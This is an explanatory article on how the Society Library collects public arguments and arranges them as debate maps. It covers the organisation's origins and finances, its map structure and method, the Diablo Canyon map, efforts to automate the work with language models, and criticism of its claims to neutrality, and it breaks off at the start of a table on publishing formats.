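# How the Society Library turns public arguments into debate maps

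## The Society Library and its idea of a debate map

The Society Library is a small American nonprofit that collects what people say about a disputed public question and arranges it as a debate map. A debate map links the question to the answers people give, the arguments for and against each answer, and the evidence behind those arguments. The organisation has worked on nuclear power, climate change, COVID-19 and artificial intelligence. Jamie Joyce founded and runs it, and her interviews and posts are the main source on how it works. She is an interested party, but there are few other sources on many points of method.

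### Origins and size

Joyce came to the project from international development. According to Foresight Institute's short profile *Jamie Joyce*, she oversaw 30 projects in more than 20 countries and represented a non-governmental organisation at the United Nations. She traces the library to Benjamin Franklin's autobiography. In the 1720s Franklin started the Junto, a Philadelphia debating club, and he wrote that its debates were to proceed "in the sincere spirit of inquiry after truth". The club later gave rise to what Joyce calls the first public subscription library in the United States. Posting as JamieTheJoyce in *Mapping policy issues with debate graphs* on the forum Hacker News, she says that Franklin's phrase moved her to found an organisation that would look for truth on policy questions at the level of individual claims. Its legal name is the Benjamin Franklin Society Library. In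 a late 2022 interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Jamie Joyce on The Society Library*, she gave a different explanation for the shorter name, saying that a society should have a library of its own ideas.

The founding date is slightly uncertain. Cause IQ's *Benjamin Franklin Society Library*, a profile that draws on tax filings, gives 2014 as the year the organisation formed. *Benjamin Franklin Society Library Inc*, an entry in a public lookup of charities, dates the Internal Revenue Service's ruling on its tax exemption to November 2014, but people may have begun work on it earlier. The organisation has 501(c)(3) status, as most American charities do, so donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income.

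The Society Library is tiny. In 2023, the latest year that Cause IQ covers, it took in $189,311, all from grants and donations, spent $47,895, and ended the year with $202,667 in assets. Cause IQ lists it as having no full-time employees. Intellispect's *Benjamin Franklin Society Library Inc*, another financial profile, lists three directors, of whom only Joyce was paid. It puts her pay at $10,000, while Cause IQ puts it at $25,240. Joyce says that her team spent thousands of hours making the nuclear map by hand. At $15 an hour, the organisation's entire 2023 spending would have paid for about 3,200 hours of work. The small budget probably explains much of why it has finished so few maps and why Joyce is now trying to automate the job with language models.

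### Scope and purpose

The Society Library is for society's ideas, ideologies and points of view, Joyce said, correcting Rutt's description of its mission as annotating all of human knowledge. She said it covers only human rights (how people define, distribute and defend them), resource management and international policy. It includes climate change and COVID-19 because they raise questions of rights and resources.

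The organisation has described a broader scope elsewhere. Its listing on a nonprofit jobs site, Idealist's *The Society Library*, describes a long-term vision that includes philosophy, spirituality and social values. Its recruiting profile, Handshake's *The Society Library*, which carries reviews by interns from the summer of 2019, describes a programme called the Internet Government, whose aim is "to reinvent (without replacing) the legislative process". The narrower scope that Joyce gave Rutt better reflects what the organisation has actually mapped.

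Joyce wants to link claims to the arguments about them. A search engine returns articles and websites in which a claim appears, but it doesn't connect the claim to the reasons people offer for it, the objections to it, or the replies to those objections. A reader finds these together only if an author has put them on one page. Otherwise, anyone who wants the whole dispute has to assemble it, which Joyce suggests might take 10,000 hours. Wikipedia comes closer because its pages link to one another, but it gives each topic a single page, and its editors have to decide what fits there. Joyce would like something closer to a page for every claim.

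The purpose of the maps seems to have changed. In an early fundraising page for its climate project, The Society Library's *Great American Debate*, the organisation argued that Americans repeat the same debates partly because they lack access to the same information, and offered a formal process through which they could "come to consensus on what's fact and what's fiction". By late 2022 Joyce was telling Rutt that the library never identifies a claim as true or untrue. Its analysts look for the best case on each side, mark where they found no evidence, and leave readers to judge for themselves. This aim is more modest and easier to achieve, because a map may give readers an orderly view of a dispute even if they disagree as much as before.

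### What a map contains

Joyce describes the structure from the top down, starting with a question. The next level holds positions, which are the different answers people give to the question. Each position has arguments that support or refute it, and an argument is a set of claims that someone offers together. A claim is a single statement that a reader could dispute on its own, and any claim can have further arguments for and against it. Evidence is the material behind a claim, such as a study or a set of figures.

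An invented fragment shows how the pieces fit:

- **Question:** What should happen to an ageing nuclear plant?
  - **Position:** It should stay open.
    - **Argument (supports the position):** Nuclear power is the safest way to make electricity, and the state should keep its safest plants running.
      - **Claim:** Nuclear power is the safest way to make electricity.
        - **Evidence (supports the claim):** A study that compares deaths per unit of electricity across energy sources.
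        - **Argument (refutes the claim):** Such comparisons leave out harm that the waste may do centuries from now.
      - **Claim:** The state should keep its safest plants running.
        - **Argument (qualifies the claim):** Only while repairs cost less than a replacement that is nearly as safe.

Every entry in the fragment is a node, and the labels in brackets are relations, which show how one node bears on another. Splitting the argument in two separates its first claim, about how the world is, from its second, about what the state ought to do. This is useful because someone may well accept one and reject the other. In ordinary debate, people tend to make both claims in the same sentence, so an objection to either sounds like an objection to both.

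Joyce says a reader can open a node in the organisation's database and find different wordings of the claim, the quotation an analyst derived it from, archived links to the sources, and related media such as video clips or graphics. One wording might be written for a nine-year-old and another in technical terms. The Society Library's *Statement on Changes in Preferred Terms* says the software can also store several terms and definitions side by side where people dispute the vocabulary. All of this is stored under one identifier for each claim, so when the same claim appears in a newspaper, a podcast and a government report, the analysts attach all three to a single node.

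Joyce calls this store of material a "library" or a "debate map", depending on how people use it. Readers browse the library by picking a claim and choosing the medium and reading level that suit them. They use the debate map to answer a question, and for that the relations matter most.

### Mapping one argument and mapping a debate

Many diagrams of reasoning are argument maps, which *Mapping the Structure of Debate* (Yoshimi, 2004) distinguishes from debate maps. An argument map shows how the premises and objections in one argument, or a few, bear on a conclusion. Yoshimi defines a debate map as one whose nodes are whole arguments, joined by two relations, support and dispute. Each node could then open into its own argument map, which would make the whole "a graph of graphs".

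Mapping many arguments together shows structures that someone diagramming a single argument is unlikely to notice. Yoshimi defines a thread as a set of arguments that dispute one another, a point and its counterpoints. A debate consists of several threads that grow from one root argument. A front is where competing families of arguments meet.

Joyce's maps span a whole debate, as Yoshimi's do, but they also break each argument into its claims, so that an objection can link to the exact claim it attacks. This precision requires many more nodes and a decision about every link between them. Yoshimi uses "position" to mean a set of arguments connected by support, whereas Joyce uses it to mean an answer to the question, with the arguments underneath.

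Deciding whether a link belongs on the map can be difficult. Yoshimi proposes three conditions for one argument to dispute another. The disputing argument's conclusion must negate a statement in the target argument, the disputing argument must be relevant to the target, and its author must intend it as a challenge. Meeting all three conditions is strong evidence of a dispute but does not guarantee one. Yoshimi constructs an odd case in which an author meets them by unknowingly attacking a copy of the same argument.

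Relevance causes the most trouble. Yoshimi tests for it by turning the target into a question and checking whether the reply offers an answer. Suppose one person argues that a computer can think if it passes the Turing test, which requires it to converse so well that a judge takes it for a human. Another replies that computers cannot think because they cannot be creative. The target becomes "Can computers that pass the Turing test think?", and the reply doesn't address that question, so it belongs elsewhere on the map, as a challenge to the general claim that computers can think. A keyword search would return both arguments together because they share most of their words. Joyce has had the same difficulty with software. In a talk on applying her methods to AI safety, Foresight Institute's *Bridging to the Gap to the Security Field*, she named linking premises by their meaning as one of the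 challenges.

Yoshimi's theory came out of *Can Computers Think?*, a large set of handmade charts of the debate over machine intelligence. Yoshimi worked on it with Robert Horn and others from 1992 to 1997. The team read more than 400 academic articles and books and extracted 801 arguments from over 380 authors. They sorted these into 77 regions, each around a question such as whether computers can be creative or have free will. The team also drew "focus boxes" for views that many people attacked but hardly anyone had stated in print. These were general statements to which the opposing arguments could attach. A position at the top of one of Joyce's maps serves much the same purpose.

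The idea of mapping a whole debate already existed when Joyce took it up, and so did online debate maps. Debategraph, which began in 2008, and Kialo, which opened in 2017, are websites where users build these maps together. The Society Library instead gives the work to analysts, often librarians, whom it trains in its own method.

The Society Library also uses much less polished sources than Horn's team did. Yoshimi models debate maps on published scholarship, assuming that peer review has already removed most of the repetition and irrelevance. The Society Library reads scholarly articles too, but it adds news stories, television clips, websites and politicians' statements, which nobody has filtered in this way, so its analysts have to do it themselves. These sources let them include arguments that never reach a journal, which may be the ones that persuade people in a public controversy.

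### The collections

In late 2022, Joyce described only one of the four main collections as published, the one on nuclear energy, which maps the debate over Diablo Canyon, California's last working nuclear plant. She said the climate collection, which grew out of the Great American Debate, and the COVID-19 collection were not ready for publication. The COVID-19 work had started on one very small grant and stopped before it was complete. It is unclear whether either collection has been published since. The AI collection is more recent. Filmer (2023), a supporter with no direct affiliation, posted *Society Library seeking contributions for canonical AI Safety debate map*, which passed on a request for experts to suggest papers and positions. Some of that work was public by July 2024. You Are Not So Smart's *How one organization is attempting to end analysis paralysis* (2024), the page for a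 podcast interview with Joyce, linked to an analysis of AI debates, though it described the mapping as still under way. It also linked to the organisation's analysis of *Plandemic*, a 2020 conspiracy film about the pandemic, which is much narrower than the COVID-19 collection.

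## How sources become a debate map

The Society Library's analysts start with a subject, and they usually word the question only after taking many sources apart. Joyce explained the method piecemeal in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 076*, so the order of the middle steps is partly a reconstruction. It runs roughly like this:

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Topic flyover | A subject, such as nuclear energy | A list of its main topics |
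| Gathering | The list of topics | Articles, hearings, videos and posts |
| Extraction | Those sources | Single claims, each with its quotation |
| Gathering again | Subtopics that appear among the claims | More sources, more claims and further subtopics |
| Clustering | All the claims so far | Groups of claims about the same thing |
| Wording the question | The groups | One or more questions that people are arguing about |
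| Sorting | A question and the claims that bear on it | Positions, with arguments under each |
| Linking | Positions and arguments | A map with evidence, objections and replies |

### From a subject to a pile of claims

The topic flyover is a first survey that lists a subject's main topics before anyone reads closely. For nuclear energy, these included waste, safety, economics and the time it takes to build a reactor. Analysts then collect material on each topic. For Diablo Canyon, they used news, scholarly articles, economic impact assessments, hearings on earthquake safety and activists' TikToks. In *Collect, Preserve, Democratize* (2023), an interview by FFDW, a foundation that funds digital preservation, Joyce also mentioned websites where utilities dealt with the public in a town hall format. These aren't strictly government records, but she considers them highly relevant to the debate.

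An analyst extracts claims by saving a passage and rewriting its assertions as separate statements. Dawson's *Argument analysis of Andreessen's 'AI Will Save the World' article*, an outside account of this step, describes a Society Library hackathon on an essay by the investor Marc Andreessen. Participants received a spreadsheet containing all 320 of the essay's sentences and 128 summarised claims, which had been extracted with the help of software. They then added arguments that supported, refuted or refined the claims.

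One of the sentences was "AI will not destroy the world, and in fact may save it". Dawson separated its two halves and pointed out that AI could bring large benefits and still destroy the world, so evidence for the second half does little to support the first. On first reading, Dawson had agreed with nearly everything in the essay. After going through it claim by claim, Dawson still agreed with most of it but thought that Andreessen had merely asserted the central points. This is only one reader's experience, but extraction should produce this kind of result.

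Extracting claims reveals subtopics that the flyover missed. Analysts then gather sources on those subtopics and extract more claims, which reveal further subtopics. They repeat this process, and the procedure has no rule for when to stop.

### Why the question comes late

Once analysts choose a question, they keep only what helps to answer it, so a badly chosen question can exclude whole parts of a dispute before anyone has looked at them. If they began with "Is nuclear power safe?", they would have little reason to collect arguments about its cost. Joyce wants to answer the questions society is actually asking, and her analysts can't know what those are until they have seen what people argue about.

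Her main example is climate change. The analysts found about 278 subtopics that Americans debate, and all of them fitted under six questions:

1. What is climate change?
2. Is it happening?
3. What causes it?
4. What is its impact?
5. What could or should people do about it?
6. Why has this debate lasted so long?

Joyce counts the fifth question as an ought-question, about what should be done, and the other five as is-questions, about facts. This division is a little too simple, because what people *could* do is largely a factual matter.

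The Society Library's early fundraising page listed only four questions. One asked whether humans were the cause of climate change, in part or wholly. Someone who blames the sun could answer "no" but would have nowhere to put the explanation. None of the questions asked what climate change is, so there was no obvious place for people who disagree about whether the term refers to a catastrophe, a plain matter of fact or a hoax. Joyce doesn't compare this list with the later one, but the differences suggest that collecting the claims changed the questions.

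Waiting to word the question doesn't remove all the filtering. Someone still has to choose the subject and the first search terms, and a topic missing from the early sources may never turn up. The Diablo Canyon project departed from the usual order because it began with a set question about what should happen to the plant. It is the organisation's best-documented map, but it can't show how well waiting to word the question works.

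### One claim, from quotation to map

Joyce's example of a claim is that nuclear energy is the safest form of energy production. She remarked that she had just said this on a podcast, so the interview could itself serve as a source. An analyst would save her sentence with an archived link and check whether the map already had a node for the claim. The analyst would then add the quotation to that node, or make a new one if none existed.

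The next step is steel-manning, which means restating the claim in its strongest form. This takes judgement because "safest" might mean causing the fewest deaths per unit of electricity or having the least severe worst accident, and the claim is much easier to defend in the first sense. In a 2022 podcast interview excerpted in *Jamie Joyce and The Society Library* (2022), Joyce acknowledged that people still decide how to classify, tag and clean up the material.

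The analyst then links the node to others. According to Joyce's *Your Attempt To Refute Argument Maps Will Not Work* (2026), the organisation uses more than 20 types of relation. The post lists eight of them. A node can support, refute or qualify another node, presuppose it, make it less probable, or serve as its contrapositive, as evidence for it or as a counterexample to it. Joyce wrote the post in reply to the blogger Scott Alexander and had the language model Claude rewrite it in his style, so the exact wording may not be hers.

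The links below are invented, to show how some of these types would work around the safety claim:

| Entry | Relation | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy is the safest form of energy production | supports | The plant should remain open |
| Nuclear energy is the safest form of energy production | supports | The plant should remain open, but only under another operator |
| A comparison of deaths per unit of electricity | is evidence for | Nuclear energy is the safest form of energy production |
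| Solar power causes fewer deaths per unit of electricity | is a counterexample to | Nuclear energy is the safest form of energy production |
| Nuclear energy is the safest form of energy production | presupposes | Deaths are the right measure of safety |
| Reactors near earthquake faults carry extra risk | qualifies | Nuclear energy is the safest form of energy production |
| Reactors near earthquake faults carry extra risk | supports | The plant should close immediately |

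If the only labels were "supports" and "refutes", an analyst would have to file the earthquake point as a refutation, even though someone could accept it and still think nuclear energy is the safest on average. Similarly, "makes less probable" covers evidence that weakens a claim without refuting it. The contrapositive of a conditional statement reverses its two parts and negates both. "If a reactor is safe, insurers will cover it" becomes "If insurers won't cover a reactor, it isn't safe". The two are logically equivalent, so an objection to one applies to the other, even if different people said them.

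More types also give analysts more chances to choose the wrong one. Two careful analysts could easily disagree about whether a point refutes a claim or only qualifies it.

The table also shows why the result is a graph and not a tree. In a tree, each entry has only one parent. The safety claim supports two positions, so analysts would have to copy it under both, and if someone later found a mistake in the comparison of deaths, they would have to correct both copies. In a graph, the claim is a single node that can link to several positions. Joyce says that each node also has a revision history.

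### Diablo Canyon

The Diablo Canyon map is the largest handmade example for which Joyce has given detailed figures. When the work began, the plant's two reactors were due to close in 2024 and 2025. The analysts found nine positions on what should happen to the plant. Those Joyce listed for Rutt included closing it on schedule, closing it immediately, keeping it open, and turning it into a different type of reactor. Others were to keep it open only as a polygeneration plant (one that makes something besides electricity, such as fresh water), or only if its owner, the utility Pacific Gas and Electric, no longer ran it. A poll asking only whether to close the plant or keep it open would miss most of these differences.

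Joyce says the map contains 5,862 arguments, claims and pieces of evidence, drawn from over 5,000 references in roughly 8,000 hours of work. That is about four years of full-time work for one person, or 82 minutes per item. She doesn't say how many of the hours were paid. In 2022 she mentioned about 5,000 arguments, which may be a rounder figure or a narrower count.

The 82-minute average covers very different tasks. Copying a claim from a news story might take five minutes, while tracing a figure to an agency's original report might take days. The total presumably also includes time spent reading sources that yielded nothing new and linking items, which the count of 5,862 leaves out. The number of references is surprisingly high, with barely more than one item for each, whereas Andreessen's essay alone yielded 128 claims. Either the analysts merged or discarded many claims, or they consulted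 most references for just one point. In both cases, much of their work wouldn't show in the final count.

Joyce told Rutt that the climate collection held hundreds of thousands of claims. At 82 minutes each, even 200,000 claims would take about 273,000 hours, far more than such a small organisation could have put in. It must have spent much less time on most of them than on the claims about Diablo Canyon.

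In 2022 Joyce said of the map that the organisation had "completed something end to end and published it". In the 2026 post she calls it unfinished and messy, and says that work stopped when the grant ran out. Both can be true if she meant in 2022 that the map had gone through every step, and in 2026 that there was more to find. The later description is safer to rely on, because an argument may be missing only because the analysts hadn't reached it before the money ran out.

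### Automation

Joyce was trying to automate the work in 2022. A volunteer had written prompts for a language model to carry out parts of the method, and Joyce told Rutt that it did so "extremely well", though she gave no measurements. She expected people would most likely always be involved. By July 2024, according to You Are Not So Smart, her work included creating AI models that collect arguments from different points of view. In an undated post as JamieTheJoyce, she describes building the graphs with language models and agentic search, in which a model decides what to look up, reads the results and searches again. A profile on the events site Deep Tech Week lists the Society Library's tools as fact-checking models, claim collectors and autonomous research agents.

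By 2026 Joyce was reporting maps ten times the size of the Diablo Canyon one. That would be nearly 59,000 items, or 80,000 hours of work at the old pace. If she is right, automation has changed what a tiny nonprofit can attempt. But a bigger map could contain more mistakes, and the Society Library doesn't appear to have published error rates for its handmade or automated maps. Useful measures would include how often a claim misstates its source, two nodes duplicate each other, or a link has the wrong label.

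One hard step is filling in what people leave unsaid. The argument "The plant is near a fault, so it should close" needs a further premise, perhaps that the plant couldn't withstand the strongest earthquake the fault could produce. If the analyst or model supplies too strong a premise, the argument becomes easy to refute, and if the premise is too weak, the conclusion doesn't follow. Joyce told Rutt that stringing premises together seemed to be "no problem for AI". But in her Foresight Institute talk on AI safety, she named building chains of reasoning from ordinary language as a challenge.

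Matching claims that mean the same thing gets harder as a map grows. A map with 5,862 items has about 17 million possible pairs, and one ten times as large has about 1.7 billion. Clustering avoids the need to check every pair, but it may put two wordings of the same claim in different clusters. Merging claims too readily is also a mistake, because "nuclear power is safe" and "nuclear power is the safest source" need different evidence. Joyce stresses that one adjective can change what a claim means.

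*Guided Sensemaking* (Bhatia, Parent and colleagues, 2026), which describes a design for a similar system, shows how easily such details disappear. In its example, a student writes, "Collaborative documents can be very confusing, especially spreadsheets with many rows and columns." The software records the claim as "Collaborative editing is confusing" and gives information overload as the reason. The paper presents this as the system working normally, but the software has changed "can be" to "is" and dropped the spreadsheets, and the student never explicitly mentioned information overload. The student can review and revise the result before posting, whereas a politician whose speech ends up in a Society Library map normally cannot. Bhatia and colleagues leave a full evaluation of their system to future work.

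Linking claims seems to be harder for language models than extracting them. Håklev (2026), in *The Hirsch Argument Atlas*, describes using a language model to extract 10,232 claims, well over the Diablo Canyon total, from ten books by the education writer E. D. Hirsch. Håklev assumes that readers who work on argument maps already know how hard it is to get a model to record that one claim depends on another.

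In the University of Sheffield doctoral thesis *Graphical Summarisation of Argumentative Text*, Clayton (2026) tested ways of turning online debates and news comments into graphs of summarised arguments. Clayton identifies three features that make online argument hard to summarise: people wander off topic, argue about the premises of other arguments, and repeat one another. In a sample of news stories, the comments covered roughly 1.3 times as many distinct topics as the articles. One reader, for example, replied to a story about bin collections with a remark about overpopulation. Software has to decide whether such a remark belongs on the map.

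In a separate test, Clayton had software look for reasoning markers, which help to identify passages that contain an argument. The best system reached an F1 score of 0.69 out of 1. F1 combines the share of the system's finds that are correct with the share of real markers it finds. If the two shares were equal, the system would miss about three in ten markers, and about three in ten of its finds would be wrong.

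Clayton also found that a model that produced the whole graph in one go did better than a pipeline that split the job into stages. The Society Library's method has many stages, and mistakes can add up across them. If five stages each got 95 per cent of items right, and their errors were independent, only about 77 per cent of items would be right after all five. But separate stages make it easier to trace a claim back to its quotation, which Joyce cares about a great deal. Clayton's models included LLaMA-3, from 2024, so current models would probably score higher. The scores aren't an estimate of how accurate the Society Library's own maps are.

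### Records that software can't reach

Joyce found that her analysts were losing a lot of time looking for government documents, which are spread across separate websites run by hundreds of federal, state and local bodies. She told FFDW that someone studying the environmental effects of nuclear plants might need records from 15 or more agencies and have no index of which ones to ask.

The Internet Archive, the nonprofit digital library that runs the Wayback Machine, brought Joyce in to work on this problem. She led the American side of Democracy's Library, the Archive's free collection of government publications. In a post for the Archive, she says she started with a four-month study of how the United States manages its public records. According to her speaker page for FWD50, a conference on government technology, the study found more than 70 ways in which the system was broken, unlinked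 or under strain. Her team also sampled 1,000 of the more than 200,000 datasets in the federal government's catalogue and found that a quarter of the links were dead. The Wayback Machine often has a copy from before a link broke, but the statistics in that copy aren't updated.

The collection held about half a million documents in 2023. Internet Archive's *Government Information Belongs to Everyone* (2026) puts it at over 11 million items, though the two counts may not cover the same things. Merrilee Proffitt now directs the American programme, as Internet Archive announced in *Meet Merrilee Proffitt, Director of Democracy’s Library US* (2025).

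Most of the material still can't be searched by software. In her 2026 post, Joyce says that when she last checked, over 90 per cent of the US government's text collection had not been digitised. Faster software doesn't help with a report that exists only on paper, so when a search agent finds no evidence for a claim about an old power plant, the evidence may exist but never have been digitised.

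## How it tries to be neutral and complete

Analysts use their judgement at nearly every step of building a map, and any of their choices could favour one side. When Rutt asked Joyce on The Jim Rutt Show why anyone should trust the result, she pointed to the organisation's working methods, culture and openness.

### Arguing the opposite

Joyce said the organisation has 22 methods for countering its analysts' biases, though she described only a few of them. The most distinctive is claim inversion. When analysts find a claim, they state its exact opposite and make the best case they can for that. Joyce said they took the technique from a CIA "tradecraft primer", a manual for intelligence analysts. Claim inversion should stop analysts from collecting more material for a claim than against it, and it may turn up arguments that the first sources missed.

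Students learning the method state what they believe about some part of the climate debate, then research the case that they are wrong. Joyce has heard that fact-checkers can become disillusioned when evidence contradicts their beliefs, but she says her students find it thrilling. Their enthusiasm is encouraging, but it doesn't show that their maps are less biased.

Finding the "exact opposite" of a claim is hard because there can be several candidates. The opposite of "nuclear energy is the safest form of energy production" could be that it is the most dangerous form, or that some other form is at least as safe. The first is hard to defend, so it would make the original claim look good by comparison. The second is a better test because either it or the original must be true.

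Inversion also works best when a dispute has two sides. The opposite of "the plant should stay open" is "the plant should not stay open", which doesn't distinguish people who would close Diablo Canyon immediately from people who would wait for the scheduled date.

The organisation has also built search engines that draw on sources with different political leanings. These should keep an analyst from reading only one side's press, but political leaning is only a rough guide to people's positions in a local dispute. A politically balanced set of newspapers could easily miss the people who wanted the plant open under a different owner.

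### Checking whether analysts agree

Joyce said in 2022 that several people look at the same content. She described a stricter check, measuring intercoder reliability, as something for the future, once the organisation had grown. Analysts would label the same material independently to see how often their labels matched. Joyce said that poor agreement might mean that someone was biased, had noticed something the others missed, or was trying to corrupt the data. It is unclear whether the organisation has done this since. Joyce doesn't mention agreement between analysts in her 2026 reply to Alexander.

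The simple percentage of matching labels would be misleading, because people agree partly by chance. Suppose two analysts label 100 links as "supports" or "refutes" and agree on 80. If each uses "supports" 70 per cent of the time, chance alone would produce about 58 matches (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

(0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

The analysts achieved only about half of the agreement possible beyond chance. The Society Library uses more than 20 types of relation, so chance agreement is less likely and there is more room for honest disagreement.

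A high score wouldn't prove that a map was neutral, because two people with the same training can make the same mistake. It would be stronger evidence if the analysts had started out disagreeing about the plant. For an automated map, running the same model twice would mostly measure the model's consistency.

### What the virtues ask of an analyst

The organisation has a written set of virtues, which You Are Not So Smart reproduces. In practice they come to roughly this:

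| Virtue | What an analyst should do |
|---|---|
| Intellectual honesty | Examine a claim fairly, whether it comes from a scholarly article, a rant or a meme |
| Intellectual independence | Avoid getting so attached to an opinion that it causes anger or leads to dismissing someone else's contribution |
| Intellectual inclusion | Go looking for fringe and isolated views, and for the ideas of marginalised communities |
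| Earnest service | Give people a better context for thinking, without trying to change their minds |
| Love of information and individuals | Treat even an illogical statement as an attempt to express a need, and help to put it better |

Intellectual honesty is the most debatable of these. Its motto is "The Truth is the Truth Regardless of Who Says It", and Joyce's example is the conspiracy broadcaster Alex Jones. She says that Jones may garble a real fact, which an analyst can find with a little digging. Rutt said he would still be more sceptical of Jones because Jones has a record of lying. In *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work*, Alexander calls that record "a useful proxy" for people who haven't studied Jones's arguments. Joyce accepts that reputation matters when it is the only evidence available.

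These views conflict less than they seem to. An organisation this small has to check some claims last, and Jones's record of lying is a good reason to leave his until then, but it isn't a reason to ignore a document he cites.

Joyce's best evidence for inclusion comes from the COVID-19 collection. She says the analysts were picking up claims about hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin as early as March 2020, when few people were discussing either drug. Large trials later found no meaningful benefit from them, but both became major subjects of public argument. By then the organisation had no money to keep following them. Joyce doesn't say how many of the other obscure ideas the analysts collected never became widely discussed, so it's hard to tell how much effort this kind of foresight takes.

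She often hires librarians, partly because their profession already has a culture of this kind. Under the American Library Association's *Library Bill of Rights*, libraries should offer material presenting all points of view and shouldn't exclude a work because of its author's background or opinions. But librarians don't alter the books they shelve, so a tradition of not censoring books gives much less guidance on how to fairly take a text apart, rewrite its claims and choose what to put next to them, as the Society Library's analysts do.

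### Open policies and finances

The organisation has "knowledge policies" on the difficult parts of its work, such as whether to include ideas that might do harm. Joyce says they are all Google Docs, so anyone can leave a comment and her team will see it. The organisation still makes the decision, whereas on Wikipedia critics can usually edit the page themselves.

Joyce also cites the Society Library's platinum rating from GuideStar, a database of American nonprofits. She recalled that only two per cent of them had reached that level. Nonprofits earn the rating by disclosing their finances, goals and results, so it is little evidence that a map is fair. A reader might care more about who paid for the map. Joyce told Rutt that the Diablo Canyon work had a grant and that the organisation "were asked" to answer its question, but she didn't say who asked. A funder with a stake in the plant could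 influence the choice of question without changing any of the claims in the map.

### Labels in place of verdicts

Analysts never mark a claim as true or false, so their labels describe their own work. They can record that they found no evidence for a claim, that nobody has fact-checked it yet, or that it is too vague or too large to check with their resources.

Joyce's better argument for this is that readers who can see the evidence don't have to take anyone's word for it. She also appeals to freedom of thought, which she says includes the right to believe things that others consider wrong, but an encyclopedia can state that the Earth is round without stopping anyone from disagreeing.

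The organisation's refusal to give verdicts is also only partial. According to its description on Foresight Institute's page for her AI safety talk, it offers "fact-checked" knowledge, and anyone who checks facts will sometimes find that a claim is false. Some of the relations on the maps also come close to verdicts. Strictly, to refute a claim is to show that it's false, as a single real counterexample does to a claim about all reactors. On these maps, "refutes" has to mean something closer to "people offer this as a reason against", but readers who take the word literally will read each use of it as a verdict.

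"No evidence found" has a similar problem, because readers may take it to mean "false" when the analyst couldn't access the evidence. The label would be more useful with a note of where the analyst looked and for how long.

### Flat Earth and due weight

Rutt asked whether a library about the Earth would include the belief that it is flat. "Absolutely," Joyce said. She doubted that many people believe it, but thought it had attracted enough media attention to make collecting the arguments and replies worthwhile. People wouldn't then have to keep repeating the same dispute, and believers could look up the objections.

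Under Wikipedia's due weight rule, editors should cover views in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources. They therefore have little reason to discuss modern flat-Earth belief in the general article on the Earth, although the belief can have its own article. Joyce edits Wikipedia and has donated to it, but she doesn't think a few editors with time to spare should decide what counts as fact.

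She also uses a test of prominence, since media attention helps determine where she would spend a limited budget. Unlike Wikipedia's rule, her test allows a view to pass without any support from reliable sources. This suits a library of what people believe, but it also means that a publicity campaign could get an idea more space, which Wikipedia's rule is meant to prevent.

Joyce once got into an edit war over a Wikipedia page on a politically charged topic. She kept removing words she thought were biased, and another editor kept restoring them, sometimes within seconds. She received a warning that she would be put in a "timeout" if she continued. She believes the editor acted in good faith but says the bias was "kind of obvious". The editor presumably thought the same about her changes. The Society Library's analysts also have to choose the words for their maps, so they have this sort of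 dispute among themselves, although a node's revision history might show some of it.

### Can readers see the weight?

Critics on Twitter accused the Society Library of false equivalence, or making a weak view look as credible as a strong one by putting them side by side. The organisation changed its stated support for "equal inquiry into all points of view" to "equal scrutiny", which suggests that every view has to face the same tests. Joyce mentions the new wording and a written policy on the subject, but she doesn't say that analysts changed how they work.

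She replies to the critics that a map never presents ideas as equal. Each idea comes with the arguments for and against it, the evidence that analysts could find, and the labels. She compares a phrase such as "evidence suggests" to a zip file because it packs in a lot of meaning. She would rather unpack it so that readers can see who produced the evidence, what methods they used, whether anyone has reproduced it, and what sort of consensus exists. She grants that trusting experts is sometimes a good rule of thumb.

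This is a good answer for readers who follow a claim down to its evidence, but many won't. The Diablo Canyon map is too large to fit on a screen, so readers see only part of it at a time. Someone who opens a weak position may first see its arguments in their strongest form, while the objections are a level or two further down. Steel-manning also removes some useful warning signs. Once an analyst has cut the wild exaggerations from a crank's post, its claim may look much like one from a government report.

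Counting entries can also mislead. A flat-Earth map with 300 claims and one decisive reply to each would look evenly balanced, even though every claim had been refuted. A review of a thousand studies and a single contrary paper might each appear as one piece of evidence. To make the difference obvious, analysts would have to rate the evidence, which is close to giving the verdict that Joyce wants to leave to readers. Her reply therefore works much better for a single claim than for a whole map.

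Wording can bias a debate map even when the map includes all the evidence. Librarians have had this problem with the subject headings in their catalogues. LSE's *Decolonisation involves confronting the biases that exist within library collections* (2022) describes a dispute over the Library of Congress heading "illegal aliens". Librarians at Dartmouth College lobbied against the heading, and the Library of Congress agreed in 2016 to change it, but the House of Representatives blocked the change. A compromise in 2021 replaced it with "noncitizens" and "illegal immigration", which seemed to please neither side. The Society Library can store rival terms together, but it still has to show one of them first.

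Clusters matter for a similar reason. An analyst could put the cost of protecting a reactor against earthquakes under safety or under economics. If the cost goes under safety, someone who reads only the economic arguments may think the reactor is cheaper to run than it is.

### How complete a map can be

The Foresight Institute page describes the goal as a database of "all the detectable argumentation from all detectable points of view". The word "detectable" limits this goal, because what analysts can detect depends on their time and money. Joyce told Rutt that the full range of what people believe could be infinite, but that her resources are limited.

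To find gaps, the organisation can ask people who know the subject, as it did for its AI safety collection. The request that Filmer passed on covered group chats. Experts can point to material no search engine would find, though they may be less likely to mention views they don't respect.

An incomplete map can also be unintentionally biased. Work on the Diablo Canyon map stopped when the grant ran out. If work stopped after analysts had mapped the case for closing a plant but before they had started on the replies, that case would look stronger than it should. A label on each branch showing whether anyone had looked for replies would at least warn the reader.

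Two teams working independently could give a rough estimate of how many arguments are missing. Say one team finds 200 arguments, the other finds 150, and 100 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's arguments, so it may have found about half of all the arguments, which would make the total about 300. Together the teams found 250, so about 50 would be missing. The real number would probably be higher, because both teams would tend to find the popular arguments and miss the same obscure ones. Searching everything twice would also nearly double the cost of that step, and the Society Library has struggled to pay for one search.

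## How the maps are published, used and criticised

Few people will read a whole debate map. *Jamie Joyce and The Society Library* excerpts a 2022 interview in which Joyce asked how much knowledge would fit into a visualisation before it overwhelmed people. The Society Library therefore offers the same material in several forms, each of which leaves something out.

### What a reader sees

In late 2022 Joyce told The Jim Rutt Show that visitors to the organisation's website could explore the Diablo Canyon collection through a search engine, a visual map or Society Library Papers. These options may have changed since. The organisation's profile on Deep Tech Week's site, last indexed in May 2026, lists Papers alongside products called Catalog and Vote By Reason, but doesn't explain what those two do.

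The last column of this table is an inference from how the formats work:

| Format | What a reader can do | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
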